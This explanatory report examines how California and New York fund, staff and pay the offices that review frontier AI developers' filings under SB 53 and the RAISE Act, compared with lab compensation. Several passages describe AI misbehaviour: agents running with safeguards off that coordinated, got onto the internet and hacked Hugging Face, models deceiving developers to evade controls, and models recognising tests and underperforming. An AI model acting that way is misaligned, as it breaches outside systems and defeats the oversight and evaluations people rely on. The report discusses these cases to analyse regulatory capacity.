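# Technical staffing and pay gaps between US state agencies and frontier AI labs

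## What state offices must read, and what skills that takes

California and New York regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models, mainly through paperwork. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws require these companies to explain in writing how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and how they address that risk. Someone in state government needs to read those explanations critically, and many of the people with the right experience work for the companies that write them. Whether the states can hire and keep such people depends on budgets, pay, hiring rules and how hard the explanations are to evaluate.

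### What developers must file or publish

Both laws cover frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

SB 53, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The amended RAISE Act,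 in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition.

Two state offices receive reports from frontier AI labs. California's is the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is better known for responding to earthquakes and wildfires. New York's is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services.

| Document | Who owes it | California | New York |
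|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Developer's own website | Developer's own website; DIGIT may make a rule requiring a copy |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Developer's website, by the day of release | Same |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | To Cal OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | To DIGIT every three months, or on another schedule DIGIT agrees to |
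| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | To Cal OES within 15 days of discovery | To DIGIT within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Notice of imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | To a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours | Same |
| Disclosure statement (owners, addresses, contacts) | Large frontier developers | None | To DIGIT every two years, or sooner if the facts change |

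In its safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, the use of outside testers, and the security of the model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that make up the model). Each new model also comes with a transparency report, often as part of a longer document called a system card. A smaller developer's report can contain almost nothing about safety, only basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and contact details. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Because only summaries are required, it can comply without publishing any test transcripts.

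The frameworks and transparency reports required in California and New York are nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison, treats them as the same. However, California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York officials therefore have slightly firmer ground for objecting to a vague description.

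The internal-use summaries matter because they cover models the public never sees. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that the models labs run internally are often more advanced than their public ones and sometimes have fewer safeguards. In his example, from July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards off. The agents found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

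The law requires state officials to read little of this paperwork. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but SB 53 does not require it to review the internal-use summaries, and the frameworks and transparency reports do not go to any office. New York's law is similar, except that DIGIT can change part of it by making rules. The duties may also grow in California, where the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November.

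California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only that office can recover those penalties. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DIGIT can also fine a large developer $1,000 a day over a missing or false disclosure statement. In both states, the attorney general can seek penalties only from large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents. Private citizens cannot sue over violations of the RAISE Act. In California, employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

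In November 2026, New York's Attorney General announced a unit for this work, called ASSET. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), it will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise to the office's other investigations. Its head comes from the office's Economic Justice Division, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that hiring is underway.

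### Four things an office can do with a filing

Logging a filing means receiving it, dating it, storing it safely and getting it to the right colleague. Developers and members of the public reach Cal OES through a secure portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The work takes a careful administrator and decent computer security, because both laws restrict who may see the internal-use summaries. The administrator needs only enough knowledge of AI to notice that a report is urgent.

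A lawyer or policy analyst can check a framework for completeness using only the statute and what is available online. They can check whether the framework covers all ten subjects, whether the developer published and justified any material change within 30 days, and whether it described what it redacted and why. A developer can fail these checks. But according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, and developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A framework can therefore be complete even if the threshold it clearly describes is weak.

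**Judging the evidence.** The reader must decide whether the tests support the conclusion. That takes experience designing or running model evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), some statistics, and expertise in the danger at issue, such as virology or computer security. One person is unlikely to have all three. Beyond a summary, the reader also needs the test problems, the scoring rules, and a sample of what the model actually wrote. No clause in SB 53 entitles Cal OES to demand these. In New York, each large developer must name a contact to receive DIGIT's inquiries, which helps, though less than a duty to answer them would. An attorney general who sues can get documents through the ordinary court process, but only after the office has decided that the claim looks false.

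That decision also requires technical judgment. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuse a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time. To win, the state would probably need an expert who could explain why a competent tester would not have believed the statement.

Assessing incident reports takes the same kind of judgment. Suppose an intrusion like the one in July injured nobody and did modest damage. It would most plausibly count as a critical safety incident if the model had used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls. The behavior would also have to show materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. A lawyer can interpret these conditions, but someone else has to read the agents' logs and determine whether the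 model used deception.

**Rerunning the tests** is the most demanding of the four. An office would need engineers, computing power, the test problems (some of them too dangerous to circulate) and access to the model, ideally including a version without safeguards. It could learn something by buying an ordinary subscription and trying a few tests on the public product, but the safeguards would be on. Neither law gives the state a right to more access than that.

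New York's original bill came closer. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says it required developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to show the Attorney General an unredacted framework on request. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that removed both provisions and brought the bill into line with California's law. Developers must still keep whatever they redact for five years, but they have no general duty to hand it over.

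The states are looking for other ways to get testing done. Under a law passed in September 2026, California will certify independent verification organizations, private bodies that review AI models for safety. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the package also sets up a registry of AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the organizations as having "sufficient technical expertise" to review models objectively. The certifying office will still need some expertise of its own to decide what is sufficient. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports that New York is basing a research center at Binghamton University to test powerful systems on state-backed computers. To test anything beyond the public version of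 a model, the center will need the developer's cooperation or a new legal power.

### An invented example

Larkspur, a hypothetical large developer, has a safety framework that classifies a model as high-risk in biology if it can solve half of a set of difficult laboratory problems. Larkspur releases a new model and writes in the transparency report that the model solved 30% of them, fell below the threshold and needs no extra safeguards. The report includes every required heading. Should a state official believe its conclusion?

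Sample size is the easiest thing to ask about. Suppose the model solved six of 20 problems. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates compatible with that result, runs from about 12% to 54%, so the model could still be over the line. If it solved 60 of 200, the interval narrows to about 24% to 37%, and Larkspur's claim is much better supported. A lawyer can ask for the number of problems, and anyone who has taken a decent statistics course can calculate the interval.

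The official should also ask whether safeguards were on during the test. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test with those refusals in place may measure how often the model declined to help, not how much it knows. Anyone who got around the refusals would then have a more capable model than the report suggests. A lawyer can ask this question and often get a yes or no. But if Larkspur replies that it tested a version with "reduced" refusals, someone has to read the failed attempts and count how many were still refusals.

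Customers may be able to connect the model to web search, a programming environment or specialist biology software. A lawyer can spot a mismatch between the tools in the test and those in the product. But it takes people who have built such systems, and probably a biologist, to judge whether a missing tool would have raised the score from 30% to 35% or to 60%.

State offices need to judge how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's ability. Evaluators call this elicitation, and it covers everything from rewording the question to giving the model extra training on similar problems. The number of attempts alone can change the result. If a model had a 30% chance of solving every problem on each independent attempt, five attempts would solve 1 − 0.7⁵ of them, or about 83%, for a user able to recognize a right answer. In practice, a model will solve some problems every time and others never,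 so a model that averages 30% on one attempt could score anywhere from 30% to 83% on five. A lawyer can find out that Larkspur allowed one attempt, but only someone who has done this work can judge with much confidence whether its week of prompt-writing was a serious effort.

Legal training probably helps least with the last question, whether the model recognized the test. Models sometimes behave differently when a task looks like an exam, and a model that holds back would produce the reassuring score in Larkspur's report. A lawyer can ask whether Larkspur checked for this, but might accept the answer that it searched the model's written reasoning and found few mentions of being tested. An experienced evaluator would know that a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, and would ask whether the score changed when the testers disguised the problems as ordinary requests.

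A lawyer with the list could put all five questions to Larkspur. They could often judge the answers on sample size and safeguards themselves, with a little statistical help, and could partly judge the answer on tools. For elicitation and test recognition, they would need a colleague with machine-learning experience to tell a good answer from one that only sounds good. They would also need that colleague to tell them when the list is out of date.

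### The staffing gap and the pay gap

The staffing gap is the skills an office needs minus the skills it has on staff. It makes sense only skill by skill, since a surplus of lawyers does not make up for a missing evaluator. And it depends on which of the four tasks the office takes on. An office that only logs filings and checks them for completeness may have no gap at all. Suppose instead that it wants to judge the evidence behind 20 model releases a year, and that each takes an evaluator two weeks. That is 40 weeks of work, or about one full-time person, before anyone looks at an incident report or calls in a biologist. Rerunning the tests would take a team. (Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire only in September 2026, as Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported.)

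The pay gap is the difference between what a lab and the state pay for jobs that the same person could hold. A convenient measure is the pay ratio, which is lab pay divided by state pay. For example, if a lab offers a salary of $450,000 and the state offers $150,000, the ratio is 3. The ratio of total compensation, which adds bonuses, company shares, pensions and other benefits, could be quite different.

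The pay gap may be one cause of the staffing gap, but either can exist without the other. An office that needs a single evaluator might find one who prefers public service and accepts a third of the pay, or might borrow a professor for two years. Either would close the staffing gap without narrowing the pay gap. Conversely, a state could match a lab's salary on paper and still have nobody because the budget funds no such position, the civil service has no job classification (the official category that fixes a job's duties, qualifications and pay range) that fits a model evaluator, or hiring takes so long that the candidate goes elsewhere.

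## Budget records: how many people the states have paid for and hired

A state's legislature has to provide the money before the state can hire someone to work on SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In California this usually means creating an authorized position, a job the budget pays for whether or not anyone holds it yet. California's 2026-27 budget includes eleven authorized positions for SB 53, and New York's includes $10.4 million for DIGIT.

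### California's eleven positions

Governor Gavin Newsom requested at least ten of the eleven positions in his budget proposal for the fiscal year that began on July 1, 2026. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), he requested two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES, and eight positions for the Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads. The Department of Justice positions would cost $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that.

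Nobody seems to have fought over the money. Senate staff put both requests among the items that the subcommittee did not plan to discuss, and the same figures appear in the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026), which describes the final deal between Newsom and legislative leaders two days before the planned vote. The deal also includes an information technology manager at the Department of Technology, plus $360,000 for a year of temporary help or consultants. (SB 53 requires that department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including what counts as a frontier model.)

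These additions are tiny relative to the departments. Newsom's proposal included 1,914 positions for all of Cal OES and 6,093 for the Department of Justice. It also included three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets in evacuations, slightly more than Cal OES gets for frontier AI.

Cal OES's $618,000 pays for setting up two channels, one for incident reports from developers and the public and one for confidential risk summaries. The work is mostly logging submissions, although Cal OES must also send the Legislature its findings on the incidents by January 1, 2027, and annually after that. The two employees may get some help from colleagues. Newsom requested another two positions at Cal OES to write a guide to sharing information between cybersecurity and AI specialists, and the final deal funds that work for two years.

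The clearest description of the eight Department of Justice jobs is in the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)*, written in August 2025, before the bill passed. The department expected to need attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in its Consumer Protection Section, as well as outside consultants, for about $2 million a year. It said it could not absorb the cost.

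At that point the bill gave the attorney general more to do. The office would have received and reviewed developers' incident reports, written the annual report and, from 2030, received summaries of yearly safety audits. Late amendments moved the incident reports to Cal OES and dropped the audits, but the department's request stayed at eight positions and rose slightly, to $2.2 million. The eight positions may always have been mainly for investigations and lawsuits, which remained with the attorney general, or the department may never have redone its estimate. Senate staff called the request "roughly consistent" with the earlier one and did not discuss the change in duties.

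These records don't make clear whether the department will employ someone who can judge a model evaluation, because none of the four job types is clearly for evaluators. An IT specialist, for example, might have trained neural networks or might be hired to maintain a complaints database. More encouragingly, in spring 2026 the attorney general's office advertised for a technical adviser and a technology attorney to work on matters including SB 53. The adviser needed at least three years of technical experience, though not necessarily in AI.

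The department may plan to hire outside consultants for most of its technical expertise. In the same Senate agenda, it requested two attorneys, a legal secretary, and money for financial and software consultants and expert witnesses to pursue illegal online gambling. If it staffs its SB 53 work the same way, the person who reads a developer's test results could be a consultant hired after a case has begun. That consultant would help the state win the lawsuit but would arrive too late to help it decide whether to sue.

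The gambling request also gives a rough idea of how much work a small team can do. The department expected those three people to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting around three years. At that rate, eight people could handle perhaps three to five cases at once, and fewer if some of them spend their time reading filings.

### What the cost per position means

The funding comes to about $309,000 per position at Cal OES and $275,000 at the Department of Justice. These amounts cover pension contributions, health insurance, equipment and office costs as well as salaries. The Cal OES amount also covers the reporting channels, and the Department of Justice's earlier estimate included the consultants. By comparison, the advertised salary for the technical adviser topped out at about $153,000.

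The averages also hide large differences within a team, since an attorney and a legal secretary each count as one position, but they are still useful for comparing requests. The table shows what Newsom proposed for several kinds of Department of Justice work in 2026-27.

| Work | Positions | First-year money | Money per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million | $275,000 |
| California AI Transparency Act, a separate law | 4 | $1.2 million | $300,000 |
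| Warning labels on social media | 2 | $595,000 | $298,000 |
| Rules for pharmacy benefit managers | 3 | $883,000 | $294,000 |
| Illegal online gambling | 3 | $1.1 million | $367,000 |
| Helping victims with device protection requests | 1 | $175,000 | $175,000 |

The budget per position is lower for frontier AI than for pharmacy benefits. If the department had budgeted for several machine-learning specialists at close to industry pay, SB 53 would probably stand out at the top of the table. The department could still be planning to pay one specialist well and offset the cost with junior staff, but the total leaves little room for that.

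The funding starts in July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, the department expected to need $1.1 million before July 2026. It presumably relied mainly on existing staff for those first six months, as did Cal OES.

### New York's $10.4 million

New York has set aside more money but published less detail about how it will spend it. Hochul wanted $21.2 million for DIGIT. The New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026), dated May 27, lists the final amount as $10.4 million, about half that, and gives no reason for the cut.

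A figure of roughly $9 million for the RAISE Act office circulated in the spring, before the budget was final. It might be the part of DIGIT's budget meant for the RAISE Act, or an earlier number that changed. The Senate's entry lists only one total for the office, so it can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

DIGIT will do more than read filings from AI developers. Asrow (2026), the acting head of the Department of Financial Services, testified in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* that it would be a central body for digital safety and technology governance, as part of Hochul's work on online safety. She said it would be a stand-alone office supported by her department. If DIGIT spends half its money on other online harms, about $5 million is left for frontier AI.

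The Senate's entry also doesn't give a number of positions. At California's $275,000 per position, $10.4 million would pay for about 38 people. The same report lists $1.7 million for ten new employees to enforce New York's cannabis laws, or $170,000 each, and at that rate $10.4 million would pay for about 61 people. Both estimates are probably too high because they leave no money for a computer system or outside contractors. But even a third of $10.4 million would be more than California is spending on SB 53.

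New York is also funding the Binghamton research center. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the center's backing at $55 million. The center's researchers could give DIGIT valuable advice, but they will not be DIGIT employees and will not automatically receive incident reports.

### Who pays

California pays for its SB 53 positions from the General Fund, the state's main pool of tax revenue, so they compete for money every year with schools, prisons and health care. The June deal still left a projected deficit of $8.4 billion for 2029-30, and a future governor looking for savings could cut the positions even though they are labeled "ongoing."

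SB 53 has no industry fee to cover the cost of regulation, which is slightly unusual in California. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the Legislature on budgets, notes in the Senate agenda's discussion of gun regulation that the state typically charges an industry fees to cover the full cost of licensing and regulating it.

EconoTimes reports that large frontier developers in New York must fund the state's oversight through assessments, which are charges a regulator divides among the companies it oversees to recover its costs. The Department of Financial Services already funds much of its work on banks and insurers this way. DIGIT can fine companies for some violations of the duty to pay assessments.

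The cost to developers should be small. If eight large developers split DIGIT's entire $10.4 million equally, each would pay $1.3 million. That is about 0.26% of revenue for a company that had just reached the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest labs. The actual shares may be unequal, and the developers should not have to pay for DIGIT's unrelated work.

Assessments make DIGIT's budget easier to defend, since cutting it would mostly save money for AI companies. But the Legislature still decides how much DIGIT can spend, which limits how many people it can hire. This year, legislators approved half of what Hochul wanted, even though developers were going to cover some of the cost.

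### How New York has filled its jobs so far

Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Tech:NYC (2025), a technology industry group, issued a statement about it on December 19. She proposed DIGIT in her State of the State address on January 13, 2026, which Tech:NYC (2026) also welcomed.

The state advertised for a deputy director, with applications due by April 7. That was seven weeks before the date of the Senate's report on the adopted budget, so candidates had to apply before the office's final budget was known. On September 21, about five and a half months after the deadline, Hochul announced that Marc Gilman had the job. According to Spangler, Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company.

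Gilman's background suits much of DIGIT's early work, which includes writing rules and procedures, dealing with the companies' lawyers and checking whether filings are complete. But this first hire does not give DIGIT the machine-learning experience it would need to judge developers' evidence, so Gilman will have to recruit or borrow people who have it.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register. Spangler's phrase "first full-time hire" does not rule out part-time staff or people on loan from the Department of Financial Services, so Gilman probably had help. But nine months after the signing, with millions of dollars available, New York had announced one permanent, full-time employee for the office, so a budget total is a poor guide to staffing.

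The department has expanded specialist teams before. Asrow testified that it had tripled its virtual currency team over four years and increased the headcount of its insurance fraud bureau by 28% in six months. She gave these examples while presenting the governor's budget and did not give the size of either team, which matters because a small team is much easier to triple than a large one. Still, the examples suggest that DIGIT's slow start need not last, at least for jobs like those the department already knows how to fill.

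The ASSET unit is at an even earlier stage and was still hiring when Attorney General Letitia James announced it on November 17. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that the unit will work closely with the office's existing Bureau of Internet and Technology, whose staff could help with investigations from the start.

Besides the RAISE Act, ASSET handles investment scams that use fake celebrity videos, data security, intimate images shared without consent, and advertisements with AI-generated performers. In June 2027 it gets another law to enforce, on chatbot features that are unsafe for children. Those cases have identifiable victims who will file complaints, such as people who have lost their savings, while a weak confidence interval in a transparency report is unlikely to prompt any. ASSET could therefore have a fair number of technical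 staff who spend very few hours on frontier AI.

### What a more ambitious regulator would cost

A proposed ballot initiative in California would create an AI Safety Commission with far more to do than either state's current offices. Seven commissioners and their staff would review each company's plan for protecting the public, certify it every year, conduct audits and approve independent evaluators. In limited circumstances they could also delay an expansion of a company's AI capabilities.

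The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) estimates that the measure would likely cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The estimate explicitly includes hiring and keeping technical experts with specialized AI knowledge, and it also covers possible extra work for the courts and the Department of Justice. It is uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many companies the commission would regulate or how it would use its powers.

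California is spending about $3.2 million on SB 53 in 2026-27, excluding the Department of Technology manager's pay. A commission that cost $20 million a year would be about six times as expensive. The difference gives a rough idea of what it would cost for the state to judge companies' safety claims and act on the result, rather than only receive them. It doesn't measure a staffing shortfall under SB 53, which requires much less of the state. Hochul's original $21.2 million for DIGIT was a similar amount, although the RAISE Act gives the office no power to delay a model's release.

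AI companies would fund the commission through registration fees and an annual assessment of up to 0.5% of their California revenue or, in some cases, a charge based on their research spending there. At the maximum rate, the assessment would raise $20 million if the companies' combined California revenue were $4 billion. The state could also lend the commission up to $10 million to get started. Money would therefore probably not be the main obstacle to hiring, but the commission would still have to find the experts.

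Other states will face the same choices about staff and money. Illinois has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which Chip Dispatch reports will start in 2027. In a November 2026 report by an association of state chief information officers, covered by StateScoop, 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget. Those officials mainly oversee how their own governments use AI, so a state with such a budget could still employ nobody who can evaluate a safety framework.

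### How far two people's time would go

If Cal OES chose to read everything critically, which SB 53 does not require, the 20 model releases in the earlier example would take an evaluator 40 weeks, at two weeks each. Six large developers sending quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments would add 24 documents a year. At one week each, those would bring the total to 64 weeks.

After vacation, sick leave and training, one person has perhaps 44 working weeks a year, so two people have 88. That would be enough for the releases and summaries if they had no other work, but they also have to run the reporting channels, review incidents and write the annual report. If those duties take half their time, they have 44 weeks left and are 20 weeks short, even if both are experienced evaluators. If one is an administrator who can't evaluate models, 22 weeks of expert time remain, enough for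 11 of the 20 releases and none of the summaries.

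## Pay data: what states offer and what frontier labs pay

California and New York both published job notices in spring 2026. California's attorney general offered $114,000 to $153,000 for a technical adviser and $144,000 to $193,000 for a technology attorney. New York offered $172,787 to $213,995 for the deputy director in charge of the RAISE Act, the job Marc Gilman now holds. These are good salaries by most standards, but frontier labs pay a lot more. The size of the gap depends on which lab job one compares and how one values company shares.

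### Where the jobs sit on the states' pay scales

| Job | Annual salary |
|---|---|
| Technical adviser, California attorney general | $114,000–$153,000 |
| Technology attorney, California attorney general | $144,000–$193,000 |
| Chief AI engineer, California Office of Data and Innovation | $174,732–$194,892 |
| AI science adviser at Cal OES, employed by a nonprofit | $190,000–$220,000 |
| Assistant directors for policy and operations, DIGIT | $127,507–$160,911 |
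| Deputy director for the RAISE Act, DIGIT | $172,787–$213,995 |

The technology attorney's range matches an ordinary civil service classification, Deputy Attorney General IV. The California DOJ's *Special Prosecutions Attorney*, a notice for a different job in that classification, lists pay of $11,993 to $16,096 a month, or $143,916 to $193,152 a year. Under the notice, people new to state government start at the bottom of the range. A lawyer who left a lab after ten years would start at about $144,000 and take years to reach $193,000.

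California sometimes makes exceptions to this rule and lets an office hire above the minimum salary. A July 2026 notice from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) lists a starting salary of $13,313 a month, or about $160,000 a year, for a Deputy Attorney General IV with at least six years' experience. A similar exception for the technology attorney would add $16,000 a year.

The technical adviser may well face the same rule about starting at the bottom, in which case the realistic opening offer is $114,000.

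The attorney general's office can pay very senior lawyers considerably more. The California Department of Justice's *Special Assistant Attorney General* (2025) advertised a salary of $218,412, and its *Senior Assistant Attorney General, Opinion Unit* advertised $18,995 a month, or about $228,000 a year. The state's pay ceiling for senior engineers seems to be lower, whereas the labs probably pay their top engineers more than their top lawyers. *Chief AI Engineer*, a notice from the state's Office of Data and Innovation, lists a maximum salary below $195,000 for designing and deploying the state's AI applications, even though the governor must appoint the person who fills the job.

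New York has set the pay for Gilman's job about as high as it reasonably could. The range is the same as in the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Executive Deputy Superintendent for Research & Innovation*, a job notice for one of the department's senior executives. The jobs beneath Gilman's pay much less. The department's *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) offers at most $160,911 to manage DIGIT's "AI experts", plus $4,000 for working in or near New York City, and lists no signing bonus. Few government offices pay staff more than their manager, so the experts will probably earn less.

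The best-paid technical job connected with SB 53 is with the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that the Legislature established in 1988. In April 2026, CCST advertised for a senior expert to work full-time inside Cal OES for at least a year. Its listing, *AI Science Advisor to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services* (2026), offers $190,000 to $220,000, and more for an exceptional candidate. CCST employs the adviser and places them in Cal OES under a written agreement, so the state's pay scale doesn't apply. The preferred qualifications include a PhD in an AI-related field and experience training frontier models. Even the bottom of this range is $37,000 above the most that the attorney general's technical adviser can earn.

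### What the labs pay

Lab job postings usually give a range for base salary. *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered up to $500,000 for a machine-learning engineer to build data systems for training robots. That was the highest-paying of 27 open robotics jobs in September, so a safety evaluator might get less. Base salary excludes shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

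US employers must report the salary of any foreign worker they sponsor for an H-1B visa, so visa records show what labs pay particular people. McMurray's *The highest paying AI jobs* analyzes the reports filed since the start of 2025. Anthropic's average salary was about $264,000. It reported five salaries above $1 million in 2026, including two of $1.38 million for members of its technical staff, while OpenAI's highest was $685,000. Some small companies had higher averages than either lab, such as Periodic Labs, which paid its technical staff $465,000.

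These records omit shares and cover only workers who needed a visa, who may not be typical. (They are also people New York would struggle to hire at any salary, since the Department of Financial Services does not sponsor visas for its assistant directors.)

Anthropic's accounts are a better guide to total compensation. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document required to sell shares to the public, on October 26 and added its third-quarter results a week later. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports from the updated version that employees cost the company an average of $106,920 each a month, or about $1.28 million a year. That average includes everyone from the chief executive to junior recruiters.

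Most of this pay was probably stock. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, but an adjusted profit margin of 15%, or about $2.55 billion. The adjusted figure excludes stock pay and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Subtracting those charges from the $3.1 billion difference between the two results leaves roughly $1.1 billion for stock pay. If the $1.7 billion includes that stock, the average employee received about $840,000 a year in shares and $440,000 in cash and benefits. This estimate is rough because Nolan's figures are rounded and the adjustment might exclude other small items.

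OpenAI's British company had a similar mix in 2025, with higher amounts. McMurray reports that it paid 110 employees an average of over $1 million in wages and over $2 million in stock. An office that small could easily have an unusually high share of senior researchers, so these averages are weak evidence of what OpenAI pays a policy analyst in San Francisco.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November 2026, which made its employees' holdings worth about $44 million each on average, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). This wealth built up as the company grew, so the figure is almost useless as a measure of one year's pay. In *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), EconoTimes calculates the total by multiplying about 2.8 billion shares tied to options and restricted stock by $83. The result is a gross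 value, before subtracting what employees must pay to exercise their options. Someone who joins Anthropic now will receive shares at roughly the current price, and the company would need to grow enormously again for them to do as well.

The windfall might help the states a little. An engineer with $10 million can afford to work for $114,000, and some of the people at Anthropic who know most about model evaluations are presumably now in that position. They would have to deal with their shares first, because a state official who judges the safety claims of a company they partly own has a conflict of interest. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings, so many of them could not have sold everything right away.

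### Pay ratios for three jobs

A research engineer at a lab could plausibly become the California attorney general's technical adviser. Someone who works on evaluations or policy could become DIGIT's assistant director for policy, and a lab's lawyer could become the technology attorney. The table compares the midpoint of each state salary range with Anthropic's averages.

| Lab job and state job | State salary | Lab salary | Ratio, salary only | Ratio, total compensation |
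|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer and technical adviser | $133,500 | $264,000 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Evaluation or policy specialist and assistant director for policy | $144,209 | $264,000 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| Lawyer and technology attorney | $168,500 | $264,000 | 1.6 | 5.1 |

The comparison of total compensation uses Anthropic's $1.28 million as the lab figure. For the state figure, it assumes that pension, health insurance and other benefits add half of the salary, which may overstate their value. This brings the technical adviser's total to about $200,000, so the lab figure is 6.4 times as high. Even if the adviser received the entire $275,000 that California's Department of Justice has budgeted per SB 53 position, the ratio would be 4.7.

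The table's main weakness is that it uses the same lab figures in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from state pay. McMurray's and Kabir's averages both appear to mix engineers with other staff, so the real ratio is probably higher for research engineers and lower for the other two roles. The total compensation ratio would be about 2.5 for lawyers if a lab's lawyer gets half of Anthropic's average package, and about 13 for research engineers if they get double the average.

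The salary ratio also depends on which points in the pay ranges are compared. An engineer at the top of OpenAI's range, $500,000, earns 3.3 times as much as a technical adviser at the top of the adviser range. A new adviser on $114,000 would earn less than half of Anthropic's average visa salary. For technical jobs, a ratio of 2 to 3 seems about right on salary alone.

Equity accounts for most of the difference between the two ratio columns. Without stock, Anthropic's average package would be about $440,000, or 2.2 times the technical adviser's total compensation. How much the stock is worth to a candidate depends on their tolerance for risk. Before the public offering, a cautious candidate might have valued the shares at half their official price because they were hard to sell and the company might have failed, which would lower the ratio for engineers from 6.4 to 4.3. The shares now trade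 daily, so there is less reason for such a large discount.

A pension narrows the gap only a little. Suppose a state pays 2% of final salary for every year of service. An employee who works for ten years and leaves on a salary of $150,000 would earn a pension of $30,000 a year for life, or $750,000 over a 25-year retirement. That is $75,000 for each year worked, before any discount for the delay. Anthropic's average employee gets more than ten times that in stock. Someone who spends two years in government would gain very little, and perhaps nothing if the plan has a minimum period of service.

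New York's two assistant director jobs offer little job security, which is usually another attraction of government work. Both are in the "exempt class", so the department's leadership can dismiss the people who hold them at any time. The notice for the policy job lists the appointment as temporary, while the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) lists the operations job as permanent. California's technology attorney probably has more protection. Even strong job security would offset little of the pay gap. If a lab employee has a 10% chance each year of losing their job and then spends six months out of work, the expected loss is 5% of their pay. Subtracting that from lab pay lowers the engineer's ratio from 6.4 to 6.1.

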